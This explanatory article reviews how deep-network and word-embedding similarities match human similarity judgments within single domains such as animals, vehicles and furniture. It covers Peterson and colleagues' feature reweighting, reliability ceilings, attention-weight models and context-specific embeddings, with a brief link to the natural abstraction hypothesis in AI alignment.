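# How well deep networks match human similarity judgments within a single domain, and what reweighting their features shows

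## Background: comparing human similarity judgments with network features

Psychologists have long studied concepts by asking people how similar two things are. Someone who judges a dolphin to be more like a whale than a shark shows something about how they categorize animals, and a few thousand such judgments show much more. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have also measured similarity in deep neural networks, programs that learn from very large collections of images, which are often labeled. A network converts each image into a long list of numbers, and researchers compare these lists to measure how similar two images are within the network. They can then check whether the pairs that people judge similar are also similar by this measure.

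Within a single domain, meaning a set of items from one broad kind such as animals, vehicles or furniture, similarities computed from a network's features often agree only modestly with human similarity judgments. Closer agreement seems natural to expect if a network trained on human data (photographs that people took, labels that people wrote) has acquired human concepts. The agreement improves a great deal when researchers reweight the features, multiplying each one by its own weight, learned from human ratings, before they compare the pictures. The human concepts may have been in the network from the start with the wrong emphasis, or the ratings may have supplied something that the network lacked. The unadjusted comparison may also have been a poor test of either possibility.

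The answer bears on the natural abstraction hypothesis, a source of hope in AI alignment, the field that works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. The hypothesis holds that most physical systems can be summarised briefly, that human concepts are largely those summaries, and that a wide variety of learning systems will therefore arrive at roughly the same ones. For example, a gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but the rest of the gearbox responds only to its angle of rotation. If the hypothesis is right, an AI system would come to share concepts such as "tree" or "person" without special effort by its designers, who could then refer to the things people care about and expect the system to pick out the same things. Sceptics reply that languages, cultures and academic fields divide the world into different categories, and that a concept like justice may depend as much on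 human instinct and history as on anything outside us. Animals are about as favourable a test of the hypothesis as there could be, and furniture, which people sort by its human uses, is perhaps slightly less so. But the hypothesis doesn't directly predict similarity ratings. It concerns which concepts a system learns and uses, and a system could learn "mammal" well even if "mammal" counted for little in its overall comparison of two pictures.

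### Collecting human judgments

A researcher who asks people about size, colour or habitat has already decided that those properties matter. When people judge similarity instead, they have to choose the properties and weigh them, consciously or not, as Kriegeskorte and Mur (2012) point out in *Inverse MDS*. The disadvantage is that the researcher has to infer which properties they used.

The simplest method is a rating scale. Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017) used one in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, the study behind the original finding in six sets of images. They showed people two pictures at a time and asked them to rate the similarity from 0 ("not similar at all") to 10 ("very similar"). This method becomes laborious for large sets because n items make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Each of their sets had 120 images, which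 make 7,140 pairs, so at ten ratings per pair they needed 71,400 ratings per set. A person's sense of what counts as a 6 may also drift over a long session, because earlier answers are no longer in view.

An odd-one-out task needs no rating scale. People see three images and pick the one that differs most from the other two, which implies that the remaining pair is the most similar. In *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) stress that people therefore don't have to agree on what a rating of 6 means. Much of this work uses THINGS, for which Hebart, Dickter and colleagues (2019) gathered 26,107 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object that people can picture and name. Hebart's group later collected 1.46 million odd-one-out responses to THINGS images from 5,301 online workers, with three different kinds of object in each trial.

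In *Transforming Neural Network Visual Representations to Predict Human Judgments of Similarity*, Attarian, Roads and Mozer (2020) used a closely related task, in which people saw one bird and chose which of two others resembled it more. They preferred relative judgments because people tend to make them more reliably than absolute ratings.

In the third method, people use a mouse to arrange images on a screen, placing similar ones closer together. Each placement conveys several judgments, so the method is much faster than rating pairs. However, a screen has only two dimensions, and a group of similar items (such as faces among assorted objects) ends up crowded into a corner where small distances mean little. Kriegeskorte and Mur therefore had people arrange the whole set first and then a series of smaller subsets, so that the crowded items could be spread out across the whole screen. They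 then combined the results into one estimate for each pair.

All three methods share a problem, which is that how similar two items seem depends on what else is in the set. A cat and a dog, for example, may seem more alike once a bird is added. Ratings from a set of only fruit therefore reflect how people compare fruit with other fruit, and the same two pictures might well get different ratings in a mixed set.

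### From features to a similarity matrix

A deep network passes an image through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the layer before. In a network trained to name objects, the last layer produces a score for each possible name. Researchers usually use the activation values in the layer just before it as the image's features. Peterson and colleagues used four classifiers trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs in a thousand categories. Two have 4,096 features in the chosen layer, and the others have 1,024 and 2,048. In 2022, Muttenthaler and colleagues found that earlier layers matched human choices less well, which supports using a late one.

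Researchers can compare two images by taking the inner product of their network features, which means multiplying each feature of one image by the same feature of the other and adding the products. Suppose a network had only two features and gave a robin the values 3 and 1, a sparrow 2 and 2, and a horse 0 and 3. Robin and sparrow would score 3×2 + 1×2 = 8, sparrow and horse would score 6, and robin and horse would score 3. Repeating this for every pair of 120 images gives a similarity matrix with 120 rows and 120 columns, S = FFᵀ, where each row of F holds the features of one image. The average human ratings form a matrix of the same size. The researcher compares the two matrices cell by cell, counting each pair once and leaving out the comparison of an image with itself.

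Some studies use the cosine, which divides the inner product by the lengths of the two feature vectors so that an image with large values overall does not score as similar to everything. Others use a correlation. The choice made little difference in Peterson and colleagues' data, where Euclidean distance gave essentially the same results as the inner product. Raw similarity is any such measure computed from the original features, with nothing fitted to human data. It also gives an answer to an odd-one-out trial, which is the image left over when the two most similar images are paired.

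### Scores and ceilings

Some invented numbers for four pairs of animals show how the usual scores behave.

| Pair | Average human rating | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| horse, zebra | 8 | 7 | 100 |
| horse, deer | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| horse, frog | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| horse, crab | 2 | 3 | 8 |

The human ratings have a mean of 5, and their squared distances from that mean add up to 20. Network A misses each rating by one point, so its squared errors add up to 4. That leaves a fifth of the variation unexplained, which gives a variance explained, or R², of 0.80. Network B's values are on a different scale, as inner products generally are, so we first fit a straight line from them to the ratings. The resulting R² is only 0.62, because the value for the zebra is so far from the others. However, network B puts the four pairs in exactly the human order, while network A has ties. Spearman's rank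 correlation depends only on order, and it is 1 for B and 0.89 for A. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend rank measures when there is no particular reason to expect a straight-line relation between the two sets of similarities.

These scores are easy to confuse across studies. For a straight-line fit like the one above, R² is the square of the ordinary correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to an R² of 0.25. A rank correlation of 0.5 in one paper may therefore mean the match is no better than an R² of 0.25 in another.

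Neither number means much without a reliability ceiling, which is the best score a model can be expected to reach given how much people agree with one another. Suppose two separate groups rate the same pairs, and one group's average ratings predict the other's with an R² of 0.65. A network with an R² of 0.60 then predicts the ratings nearly as well as a second group of people would. If the R² between the groups were 0.90, the same network would miss a third of the variation it could be expected to explain. Peterson and colleagues report human reliability beside each of their results but do not describe how they computed it.

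For odd-one-out choices, the ceiling is a percentage, and it is below 100% because people don't always agree. Nearly everyone will separate a candelabra from a cat and a dog, but people disagree about a knife, a table and a candelabra. Hebart's group collected 25 answers to each of 1,000 THINGS triplets and put the highest achievable accuracy at about 67%. Guessing gets 33%, so a network that agrees with people half the time has covered about half the distance between guessing and the ceiling.

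Another way to compute a ceiling is to compare each person's answer with the majority answer among the rest. If four out of five people choose the candelabra, each of those four matches the majority of the others and the fifth does not, so agreement for that triplet is 80%. A model that always gave the majority answer would score 100% if it were scored against the majority. Some scores in this literature are above the ceiling, and they are not necessarily errors.

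### Levels of category

Categories nest inside one another. A sparrow is a bird, and a bird is an animal. Psychologists call the middle level basic because people usually use it to name things (bird, dog, car). Animal is a superordinate category, and sparrow is a subordinate one. ImageNet's thousand categories mix these levels and include 120 breeds of dog.

Similarity judgments are coarse-grained when the items are of different kinds, such as a dog, a lamp and a boat, and fine-grained when they are of the same kind. But studies have used very different definitions of "the same kind". Peterson and colleagues used 120 assorted animals, which vary enough that a broad concept like "primate" can explain many of the judgments. Attarian and colleagues used sixteen species of bird, four each of orioles, warblers, sparrows and cardinals, with thirteen photographs of each species. Muttenthaler, Greff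 and colleagues (2024) used even narrower categories in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*. Each fine-grained trial in their Levels dataset shows three images from a single ImageNet class, which could be one breed of dog. The same paper also applies "fine-grained" to Peterson's animals, fruits and furniture.

A poor match on one of these tests implies little about the others. With assorted animals, a network can fail because its similarities don't reflect the division between mammals and reptiles. Three pictures of one dog breed don't differ in category, so people presumably judge them by posture, setting or age. A network's errors on those pictures are unlikely to come from how it represents the concept "dog".

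### What it could mean for a concept to be present

Saying that a network "has" the concept of a bird can mean at least three things, and much of the disagreement over reweighting depends on which one a person means.

The weakest claim is that a concept, such as "bird", can be read from the network's features. This means that a simple rule, typically a weighted sum of the features, gives high values for birds and low values for everything else. Neuroscientists call this decoding, and it shows that the features contain the information. With thousands of features and few examples, it is easy to find a rule that works by luck, so a fair test uses images left out of the fitting.

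A more demanding sense is that the raw similarities reflect the concept, so that birds lie closer to other birds than to bats or butterflies without any adjustment. Nili and colleagues similarly distinguish decoding from what they call representational geometry, the pattern of distances among all the items. A concept can be readable and still barely affect the geometry. For example, a network might have 4,096 features on a common scale, one of which marks birds perfectly while the rest track colour, background and texture. A rule that uses only that feature would never make a mistake, but the feature contributes just one of the 4,096 terms in the inner product, and the others outweigh it. A concept is much less likely to shape the geometry without being readable, because if birds cluster together, a simple rule will usually pick them out.

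In 2022, Muttenthaler and colleagues took two measurements that correspond fairly well to these two senses. They first scored each network's odd-one-out choices using its original features. They then learned a linear transformation of those features from human choices and scored the network again on held-out images.

Finally, a network may use a concept, meaning that its behaviour depends on that concept. As Attarian and colleagues note, a classifier's penultimate layer must contain whatever the classifier needs to tell its categories apart, because the final layer has no other input. But the final layer applies a separate set of weights for each label. Researchers calculate raw similarity by taking the inner product of two photographs' features, which an ordinary classifier never does. Even if a concept can be read from the features, the network may not use it. For example, the features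 might reveal whether a photograph was taken indoors even if no label depended on it. To show that a network uses a concept, one would have to alter the relevant features and see whether the output changes, because a correlation with human ratings, however high, cannot establish this.

The natural abstraction hypothesis is mostly a claim about what systems learn and use. Similarity studies provide only indirect evidence about it, because they measure the geometry of representations and, once they fit weights to the features, something closer to how easily information can be read from those features.

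## The original finding in six sets of images

The finding comes from two studies by the psychologists Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths. The first, *Adapting Deep Network Features to Capture Psychological Representations* (2016), compared people's ratings of 120 animal photographs with the features of three image classifiers. The second, introduced earlier, added five more sets of photographs and a fourth classifier. It circulated as a preprint in 2017 and appeared in *Cognitive Science* in 2018.

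### The photographs, the raters and the networks

Peterson and colleagues gathered the 120 photographs in each set by hand, aiming for variety in pose, camera angle and kind of object. Five sets each cover one domain (animals, automobiles, fruits, furniture and vegetables), and the sixth, "various", mixes domains. In *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) count 20 to 40 narrower kinds in each single-domain set, an average of three to six photographs per kind.

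The label "automobiles" is misleading. *Extracting low-dimensional psychological representations from convolutional neural networks* (Jha, Peterson and Griffiths, 2020) found clusters of trains, bicycles, aeroplanes, tanks and horses in the same set, and more accurately calls it "vehicles". The set also contains water transport, a sled and a wheelchair. Its items differ so much in shape and setting that a network could score well without distinguishing one car from another. The animal set is also broad, but it has no dogs, even though ImageNet includes many dog breeds.

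Over 1,200 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, supplied the 428,400 ratings, ten for each of the 7,140 pairs in a set. They earned two cents for every four pairs and could do as many batches as they liked, provided they never rated the same pair twice. In the animal study, they first saw eight examples so that their early ratings would depend less on which pairs came first. The average worker gave a few hundred ratings, a small part of any one set. The averaged matrix therefore combines many people's judgments and may not match those of any one person.

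The four classifiers were AlexNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet, all published between 2012 and 2016. Peterson and colleagues took the features from each network's final hidden layer (the one just before the category scores). They standardised each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that no feature counted for more because its values were larger. The classifiers performed similarly, but VGG matched people best on every set. The six-set scores below are all VGG's, so they are the best of the four classifiers' results rather than typical ones.

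The choice of layer made a real difference. Peterson and colleagues tested every layer of AlexNet, with reweighting, and agreement with people rose as they went deeper. It peaked at the final hidden layer for all six sets and fell again for the category probabilities that AlexNet produces as its output. If the match came simply from naming the objects correctly, one would expect the output to do at least as well as the layer before it. (The output also has fewer values to weight, which may account for some of the fall.)

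### Agreement before any fitting

The raw similarities from VGG had an R² of 0.58 for animals, 0.51 for automobiles, 0.37 for the "various" set, 0.27 for fruits, 0.27 for vegetables, and 0.19 for furniture.

Peterson and colleagues call the raw features a reasonable first approximation to human judgments, which seems fair for animals but generous for furniture. The R² of 0.58 for animals corresponds to a correlation of 0.76, even though the network was not trained to judge similarity. Agreement is much weaker for furniture, where raw similarity leaves about four fifths of the variation in the ratings unexplained.

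The ranking as a whole doesn't support the idea that networks match people better on natural kinds. Animals come first and furniture last, which someone who favours the natural abstraction hypothesis might see as support. But fruits and vegetables are as natural as animals and score about half as much, while the vehicles, nearly all of them man-made, score close to the animals. Part of the shortfall for fruits and vegetables arises because people agree less about them.

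The animal score also depends on how researchers prepare the features. In the 2016 study, Peterson and colleagues got a raw R² of only 0.43 from VGG, 0.35 from GoogLeNet and 0.32 from a version of AlexNet. The ratings seem to have stayed the same, because they later describe the 2016 results as preliminary results for the same animal set. They do not explain why VGG's score rose from 0.43 to 0.58. One likely cause is standardising the features, which the 2016 paper does not mention. Another is the version of VGG, which had 16 layers in 2016 and, according to Jha and colleagues, 19 in the later study.

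Standardising uses no human ratings, so 0.58 still counts as raw similarity under the definition used here. However, Attarian and colleagues object that subtracting the mean changes the angles between feature vectors, which the classifier uses to assign labels. If standardising did cause the jump, a routine step in preparing the data raised the R² by 0.15 without revealing anything new about human concepts. That is a good reason to be cautious about interpreting the exact size of a raw score.

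### What the raw similarities missed

Peterson and colleagues used two older techniques from psychology to see which animals the network misplaces, since a single score doesn't show this. Multidimensional scaling turns a similarity matrix into a flat map, on which similar images lie close together. Hierarchical clustering turns the matrix into a tree by starting with every image on its own and repeatedly merging the most similar groups. The last mergers, at the top of the tree, show the broadest divisions.

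The map of the human ratings had tight, well-separated groups, and the tree had nine clusters that were easy to name. The groups included primates, birds, rodents, wild cats, grazing animals, and a combined group of reptiles and amphibians. The map of the raw VGG similarities made sense at a small scale, with zebras next to other zebras, but it lacked the major divisions. The VGG tree also lacked much of this structure.

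When Peterson and colleagues sorted a second set of 120 animal photographs into three groups by raw similarity, primates ended up with four-legged animals, and small land animals with marine ones.

Grouping animals of the same kind, such as zebras with zebras, settles only about 2 to 4% of the 7,140 pairwise comparisons, because each kind has only three to six photographs. The rest depend on how the network relates different kinds, for instance whether a mouse is closer to a squirrel than to a lizard.

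The plots show that the division has little influence on raw similarity. This is a weaker claim than the one Peterson and colleagues make, who take the plots as a sign of what information is missing from the network's features. Both plots start from raw inner products, which a division can barely affect even when a simple rule could read it from the features. The map also compresses 4,096 features into two dimensions. The plots cover only animals, so neither study offers a comparable picture of what goes wrong with furniture, where the raw match is worst.

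### Giving each feature a weight

Raw similarity, S = FFᵀ, adds up the products of matching features. Reweighting puts a weight in front of each product. Where f_ik is the value of feature k in image i, the similarity of images i and j becomes

s_ij = Σ_k w_k f_ik f_jk

In matrix form this is S = FWFᵀ, where W is a diagonal matrix of the weights. If every weight is 1, the formula gives raw similarity. Because W is diagonal, each feature of one image is multiplied only by the same feature of the other. A full linear transform could also combine different features, but for VGG it would need 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or nearly 17 million. Peterson and colleagues used a diagonal matrix because it needs less data and because they assumed that the required change was as simple as possible.

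The formula multiplies features together, but the weights themselves enter only as a plain sum. Finding them is therefore an ordinary linear regression problem. Each pair of images is one case, its average rating is the outcome, and the 4,096 products f_ik f_jk are the predictors. With so many predictors, ordinary regression would fit accidents in the ratings along with real patterns. Peterson and colleagues therefore used ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large weights. With r_ij as the average human rating, it looks for the weights that minimise

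Σ (r_ij − Σ_k w_k f_ik f_jk)² + λ Σ_k w_k²

where the first sum runs over the pairs used for fitting. A larger λ pulls the weights closer to zero, so that a feature gets a substantial weight only if it improves the predictions enough to justify the penalty. The best values of λ were between 2,000 and 9,000.

This procedure allows negative weights, so describing the weights as emphasis is a little imprecise. A positive weight has the same effect as scaling a feature by √w_k in every image before taking the inner product. A negative weight makes two images count as less similar when they share a high value on a feature, which scaling cannot do. Attarian and colleagues thought negative weights made little sense and required every weight to be zero or more, which slightly improved their predictions.

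Peterson and Griffiths also fitted five of the sets without negative weights, using a version of AlexNet whose features are either on or off. Only 122 to 302 of the 4,096 features received any weight. The R² ranged from 0.31 for automobiles to 0.56 for animals, well below VGG's R² with unrestricted weights. But the network and the type of feature also differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much the negative weights contribute.

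### A worked example with chairs and tables

Suppose a network has two features, shape (1 for a chair, −1 for a table) and material (1 for wood, −1 for metal). A wooden chair is then (1, 1), a metal chair (1, −1) and a wooden table (−1, 1). Suppose people rate the similarity of the three pairs at 7, 3 and 1 on the scale from 0 to 10. Subtracting 5, the middle of the scale, gives the human values in the table.

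| Pair | Shape product | Material product | Raw similarity | Human value | With weights 3 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wooden chair, metal chair | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| wooden chair, wooden table | −1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| metal chair, wooden table | −1 | −1 | −2 | −4 | −4 |

Raw similarity adds the two products, so a difference in shape lowers similarity as much as a difference in material. The wooden chair is therefore equally similar to the metal chair and to the wooden table. The people in this example care more about shape and consider the two chairs much more alike than the two wooden objects. The raw R² is 0.57. Multiplying the shape product by 3 and leaving the material product unchanged reproduces all three human values exactly, without adding any new features to the network's own.

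This perfect fit proves very little, however, because two weights and a constant can fit any three ratings of these pairs. People could instead have rated the two chairs −2, the two wooden items −4, and the metal chair and wooden table 2, which would make the pair with nothing in common the most similar. Weights of −2 for shape and −3 for material, with a constant of −3, would fit those ratings just as exactly.

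To tell the two sets of weights apart, we need data that wasn't used to fit them. If we add a metal table, (−1, −1), the weights of 3 and 1 predict that it will be most similar to the wooden table, with a value of 2, and least similar to the wooden chair, with −4. The perverse weights predict that the metal table and the wooden chair will be the most similar pair. New ratings would show which weights are wrong. VGG has 4,096 weights rather than two, so this test matters much more for it.

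### Results on held-out pairs

Peterson and colleagues divided the pairs in each set into six parts. They learned the weights from five parts (about 5,950 pairs), used those weights to predict the ratings in the sixth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part.

| Set | Raw R² | R² on held-out pairs after reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Automobiles | 0.51 | 0.79 |
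| Various | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| Fruits | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Vegetables | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Furniture | 0.19 | 0.67 |

Reweighting raised the average R² from about 0.37 to 0.68, but the gains differed a lot between sets. Peterson and colleagues say that it explained nearly twice the variance for all the sets, which is true of the average but not of every set. The R² for animals grew by less than half, while the R² for furniture more than tripled. Furniture had the lowest R² before reweighting and ended well above fruits and vegetables, so its raw score was a poor guide to how well VGG's features could predict the ratings with suitable weights.

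In the 2016 study, reweighting also improved networks other than VGG, raising the animal score from 0.35 to 0.72 for GoogLeNet and from 0.32 to 0.69 for the version of AlexNet. Having thousands of weights to adjust doesn't by itself explain the gain, since the R² never rose above 0.01 when Peterson and colleagues shuffled the features before fitting.

Reweighting also restored most of the structure that the plots had lost. For animals, the new map was almost identical to the human one, and the tree improved mostly in its top branches, which show the broad divisions. Peterson and colleagues do not say whether they drew these plots from predictions for held-out pairs. If they used the fit to all the animal pairs, which had an R² of 0.91, the plots would partly reproduce the ratings used in that fit.

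Even the held-out scores come from a fairly easy test. Each photograph belongs to 119 pairs, so when a frog and a lizard are paired in the test part, about 98 other pairs containing each photograph are in the fitting parts. The weights may therefore reflect quirks of the individual photographs, and the gain is smaller when the test photographs are all new. Peterson and colleagues also chose λ by its performance on held-out pairs, which probably raises the scores slightly.

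Attarian and colleagues found a similar improvement when they applied the method to their bird photographs, using a different task in which people chose which of two birds looked more like a third. Raw VGG similarities predicted 67.8% of the choices, against 50% for guessing, and the reweighted similarities predicted 78.0% of choices not used in the fitting. They tuned the penalty to give the method its best score, so 78.0% may be a little high. Still, the gain appears even among birds, a much narrower domain than Peterson's animals.

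Features that predict similarity better are not necessarily better for recognising animals. In 2016, Peterson and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 1,740 photographs of 19 kinds of animal, including bears, cows and gorillas. Its average score was 0.94 with VGG's original features and 0.89 with the reweighted ones. To get non-negative weights for rescaling the features, they used a form of regression that tends to set many weights to zero, which may have discarded features that help to tell the animals apart. The score of 0.94 means that a simple rule could separate the 19 kinds almost perfectly using the same sort of features whose raw similarities had not clearly separated the major groups of animals. But "gorilla" is much narrower than "primate", so this doesn't directly test whether a simple rule could also separate the broad groups.

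## The view that the concepts are present but weighted differently

A simple classifier could tell nineteen kinds of animal apart almost perfectly from VGG's features, so the low raw scores may come from how much each feature counts rather than which features the network has. Peterson and colleagues lean towards this reading and compare the learned weights to what psychologists call dimensional attention, the tendency to give some properties more weight than others when comparing two things.

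VGG learned to separate a thousand categories, from dog breeds to kitchen utensils, so it presumably needed features that respond to fur, wheels and handles as well as to peel and stalks. A person comparing two fruits can ignore the features for wheels. Within a single domain, some features should therefore matter more and others less, even if the person and the network have identical features.

The simplicity of the adjustment also supports this view. Multiplying a feature by a constant changes how much it counts but can't turn it into a different feature. Peterson and colleagues argue that if people relied on properties that VGG didn't represent, correcting the mismatch would have required nonlinear transformations, and therefore either far more human ratings or a redesigned network. Instead, one weight per feature was enough for a large improvement on held-out pairs.

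Equal weights are also an odd starting point for a single domain. Peterson and colleagues standardised every feature, apparently within each set of 120 photographs. A feature that responds to wheels would hardly vary across photographs of fruit, and that variation would be mostly noise. Standardising scales the noise up, so the feature counts as much as one that separates citrus fruits from berries. A person comparing fruits this way would have to attend equally to 4,096 properties, many of them unrelated to fruit.

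### How people weight properties

Robert Nosofsky's 1986 paper *Attention, Similarity, and the Identification-Categorization Relationship* contains the best-known mathematical account of attention weights. Nosofsky treats each item as a point in a space whose dimensions are properties such as size. The distance between items i and j is

d_ij = c (Σ_k w_k |x_ik − x_jk|^r)^(1/r)

where x_ik is the value of item i on dimension k, and w_k is the attention that the person gives to that dimension. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, so more attention to one dimension leaves less for the others. The constant c reflects how finely the person tells items apart. If r is 1, the differences on each dimension simply add up, and if r is 2, the formula gives ordinary straight-line distance. Similarity then falls off exponentially as distance grows.

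Suppose we score three fruits from 0 to 10 for size and sweetness. A cherry gets 1 and 7, a lemon 4 and 1, and a watermelon 10 and 7. With c and r both set to 1, the distances depend on attention as follows.

| Attention to size | Attention to sweetness | Cherry to lemon | Cherry to watermelon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 1.8 |

Someone packing a lunchbox might attend mostly to size and judge a cherry more similar to a lemon than to a watermelon, while someone making a dessert might attend mostly to sweetness and judge it much more similar to the watermelon. They would give opposite answers even though both know how big and how sweet all three fruits are.

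The weights that Peterson and colleagues fitted play nearly the same mathematical role. With r = 2 and c = 1, squaring Nosofsky's distance gives

d_ij² = Σ_k w_k x_ik² + Σ_k w_k x_jk² − 2 Σ_k w_k x_ik x_jk

The last sum is the weighted inner product from the reweighting formula. Each of the other two sums depends on only one of the items. If these two sums are about the same for every item, a larger weighted inner product means a smaller attention-weighted distance. The match isn't exact, because Peterson and colleagues allowed negative weights, which are hard to interpret as attention.

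Attention models of this kind are now common in research on category learning. Carvalho and Goldstone (2022), in *A Computational Model of Context-Dependent Encodings During Category Learning*, think these models capture how people emphasise different features for different categories but still adapt too little to local changes.

Amos Tversky's *Features of Similarity* (1977) had already shown that the weights depend on which other items are present. He asked people which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the options were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, about half chose Sweden and just over a third chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, about 60% chose Hungary and about one in seven chose Sweden. Tversky proposed that people sort the options into groups, and that a property counts for more when it helps with the sorting. In the first set, people could group Poland and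 Hungary as communist countries, which left Austria with Sweden, while in the second they could group Sweden and Norway as Nordic, which left Austria with Hungary. By the same reasoning, a property that every item shares doesn't help with sorting, so being an animal should count for very little in a set that contains only animals.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman complained that calling two things similar means almost nothing until someone says in what respect. In *Respects for Similarity* (1993), Medin, Goldstone and Gentner agreed that similarity needs a respect but denied that this makes it arbitrary. They argued that people settle on the respects in fairly systematic ways, partly through the act of comparing. *Context Matters* (Iordan, Giallanza and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of how this might work. Asked whether a dog or a wolf is more like a car, many people would probably say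 the dog, because domesticity is one of the few properties that could settle the question.

*Context Effects on Human Judgments of Similarity* describes a crowdsourcing experiment in which people consistently rated two words as more similar when the previous judgment had brought a relevant relationship to mind.

These findings show that people don't use one fixed set of weights when they judge similarity, so there is no particular reason to expect equal weights to reproduce their judgments. The best evidence comes from the many studies in which psychologists had people rate animals or objects on a list of properties and used those ratings to predict similarity judgments. Iordan and colleagues estimate that such predictions explain about a third of the variation in the judgments. Weighting the properties by regression raises this to about half at best, and their example is a correlation of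 0.65, or an R² of 0.42. The lower figure doesn't mean that the raters lacked concepts such as size or fierceness. If people's own ratings need reweighting, the need to reweight VGG's features is not, on its own, evidence that the network lacks those concepts.

### Six dimensions for animals

If people compare animals by attending to a few properties, a few dimensions should be enough to predict their judgments. Jha and colleagues tested this with VGG's features and the same human ratings. They passed each photograph's features through a narrow linear layer, which turns 4,096 values into a handful of weighted sums, and predicted the similarity of two photographs from the inner product of their sums. They fitted the layer to the human ratings and tested it on held-out photographs.

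If B is the matrix of the layer's weights and f_i is the list of features for image i, the predicted similarity is

s_ij = (B f_i) · (B f_j) = f_iᵀ (BᵀB) f_j

The matrix BᵀB replaces the diagonal matrix W. Because BᵀB is generally not diagonal, this is a full linear transform restricted to a small number of dimensions.

Six dimensions were enough for an R² of 0.6 on the animals. The photographs split into primates and everything else with two dimensions, but with six the clustering tree looked much like the one from the human ratings. To find out what the dimensions represented, Jha and colleagues rotated them so that they no longer overlapped and lined up the photographs along each one. The most important dimension ran from non-mammals to mammals, and the fourth separated birds from other animals. Dimensions for the same concepts appeared in all six rounds of fitting.

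Other sets gave similar results. In the "various" set, one dimension ran from inanimate objects to dogs and humans, and another separated natural things from artificial ones. In the vehicle set, one dimension separated water transport from land transport. The main vehicle dimension seemed to depend on the number of wheels, but Jha and colleagues were less sure of that interpretation.

These dimensions are good evidence that something like "mammal" can be read from VGG's features, because a weighted sum can only use values that the network has already computed. They also fit the attention account, in which a person compares animals by a few broad properties. However, Jha and colleagues named the dimensions by looking at the photographs, and it is easy to see a familiar category in a row of pictures.

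The R² of 0.6 is also only a small improvement, because the raw features already reach 0.58 on the same animals. For vehicles, Jha and colleagues settled on sixteen dimensions with an R² of 0.45, which is below the raw score of 0.51. The main achievement is therefore compression, since a few dimensions match human judgments about as well as thousands of raw features do.

Wider layers improved the match more in some domains than in others. With 64 dimensions, the R² was 0.64 for animals. It was 0.33 for furniture, up from a raw score of 0.19, and only 0.30 for both fruits and vegetables, up from 0.27. If VGG contains the properties people use to compare fruits, this method found few of them.

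### Word embeddings within one domain

Researchers have found similar effects of context in word embeddings, which represent each word by a list of numbers. A program such as word2vec learns these numbers from text, giving similar lists to words that appear in similar surroundings. The raw similarity of two words is the cosine between their lists.

Iordan and colleagues suspected that such embeddings match human judgments poorly because they mix many subjects together. They trained word2vec on Wikipedia articles about animals, on articles about transport, and on several broader collections. They then compared the raw similarities with human ratings of all 45 pairs of ten animals and all 45 pairs of ten vehicles. The table gives the correlations. The row for web pages comes from GloVe, an embedding another group had already trained.

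| Training text | Words | Animals | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal articles | 70 million | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Transport articles | 50 million | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| Animal and transport articles | 120 million | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| All of English Wikipedia | 2 billion | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| Web pages | 42 billion | 0.21 | 0.51 |

For animals, the embedding trained on the animal articles matched human similarity judgments far better than the one trained on all of Wikipedia, which had nearly thirty times as much text. Adding the transport articles to the animal articles lowered the correlation from 0.71 to 0.53, even though the training text still included every animal article. The animal-article embedding also beat BERT, a larger language model that adjusts each word's numbers to the surrounding sentence, which reached 0.42 for animals. The effect was much smaller for vehicles, where the embedding trained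 on all of Wikipedia did nearly as well as the one trained on the transport articles.

These embeddings were trained without human similarity ratings. Choosing the right articles was enough to improve the match, which makes it more plausible that mixing contexts can cause a poor raw match. But training on different text produces new features, so this experiment can't show that the general embedding already had the right ones.

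The improvement for animal words may also be a poor guide to what context would do for VGG, because words can have several meanings and photographs mostly don't. The ten animals included "seal", "bear" and "duck", which all have other meanings in general text, and restricting the articles removes many of those other uses. Iordan and colleagues don't think the number of meanings explains the difference between their animal and vehicle results, but they did notice that the animal words tended to have more meanings, which may have contributed.

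In another experiment, they left the general embedding unchanged and tested whether it contained particular properties. To measure size, they drew a line through the embedding from small animals (bird, rabbit, rat) to large ones (lion, giraffe, elephant) and recorded where ten other animals fell along it. In the embedding from all of Wikipedia, these positions correlated at 0.60 with human ratings of size. The correlation was 0.74 for how aquatic the animals are and 0.63 for furriness, but only 0.29 for intelligence.

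The raw similarities from this embedding had a correlation of just 0.15 with human judgments of the same animals. So properties that people could well use to compare animals were readable from the embedding, even though its raw similarities hardly matched human judgments. With ten animals, each of these correlations is quite uncertain, but the result is close to what the view predicts and didn't require fitting anything to human ratings.

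Iordan and colleagues then used regression to weight twelve such properties for each domain. They left out one animal or vehicle at a time, learned the weights from the 36 pairs that didn't involve it, and predicted the similarity of the other nine pairs. The predictions improved significantly for every embedding they tried. The best correlations, 0.75 for animals and 0.78 for vehicles, came from the embeddings trained on articles about a single domain. These correspond to R² values of 0.57 and 0.61, about nine tenths of the maximum that the agreement between raters allows.

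Both choosing the properties and weighting them mattered. The twelve properties predicted similarity judgments less well with equal weights. Fitting a weight to each of the embedding's 100 original dimensions, as Peterson and colleagues did with VGG's features, also worked less well, which isn't surprising with only 36 pairs to learn from. Iordan and colleagues conclude that the human-like relationships "appear to be present, but previously inaccessible" in the general embeddings.

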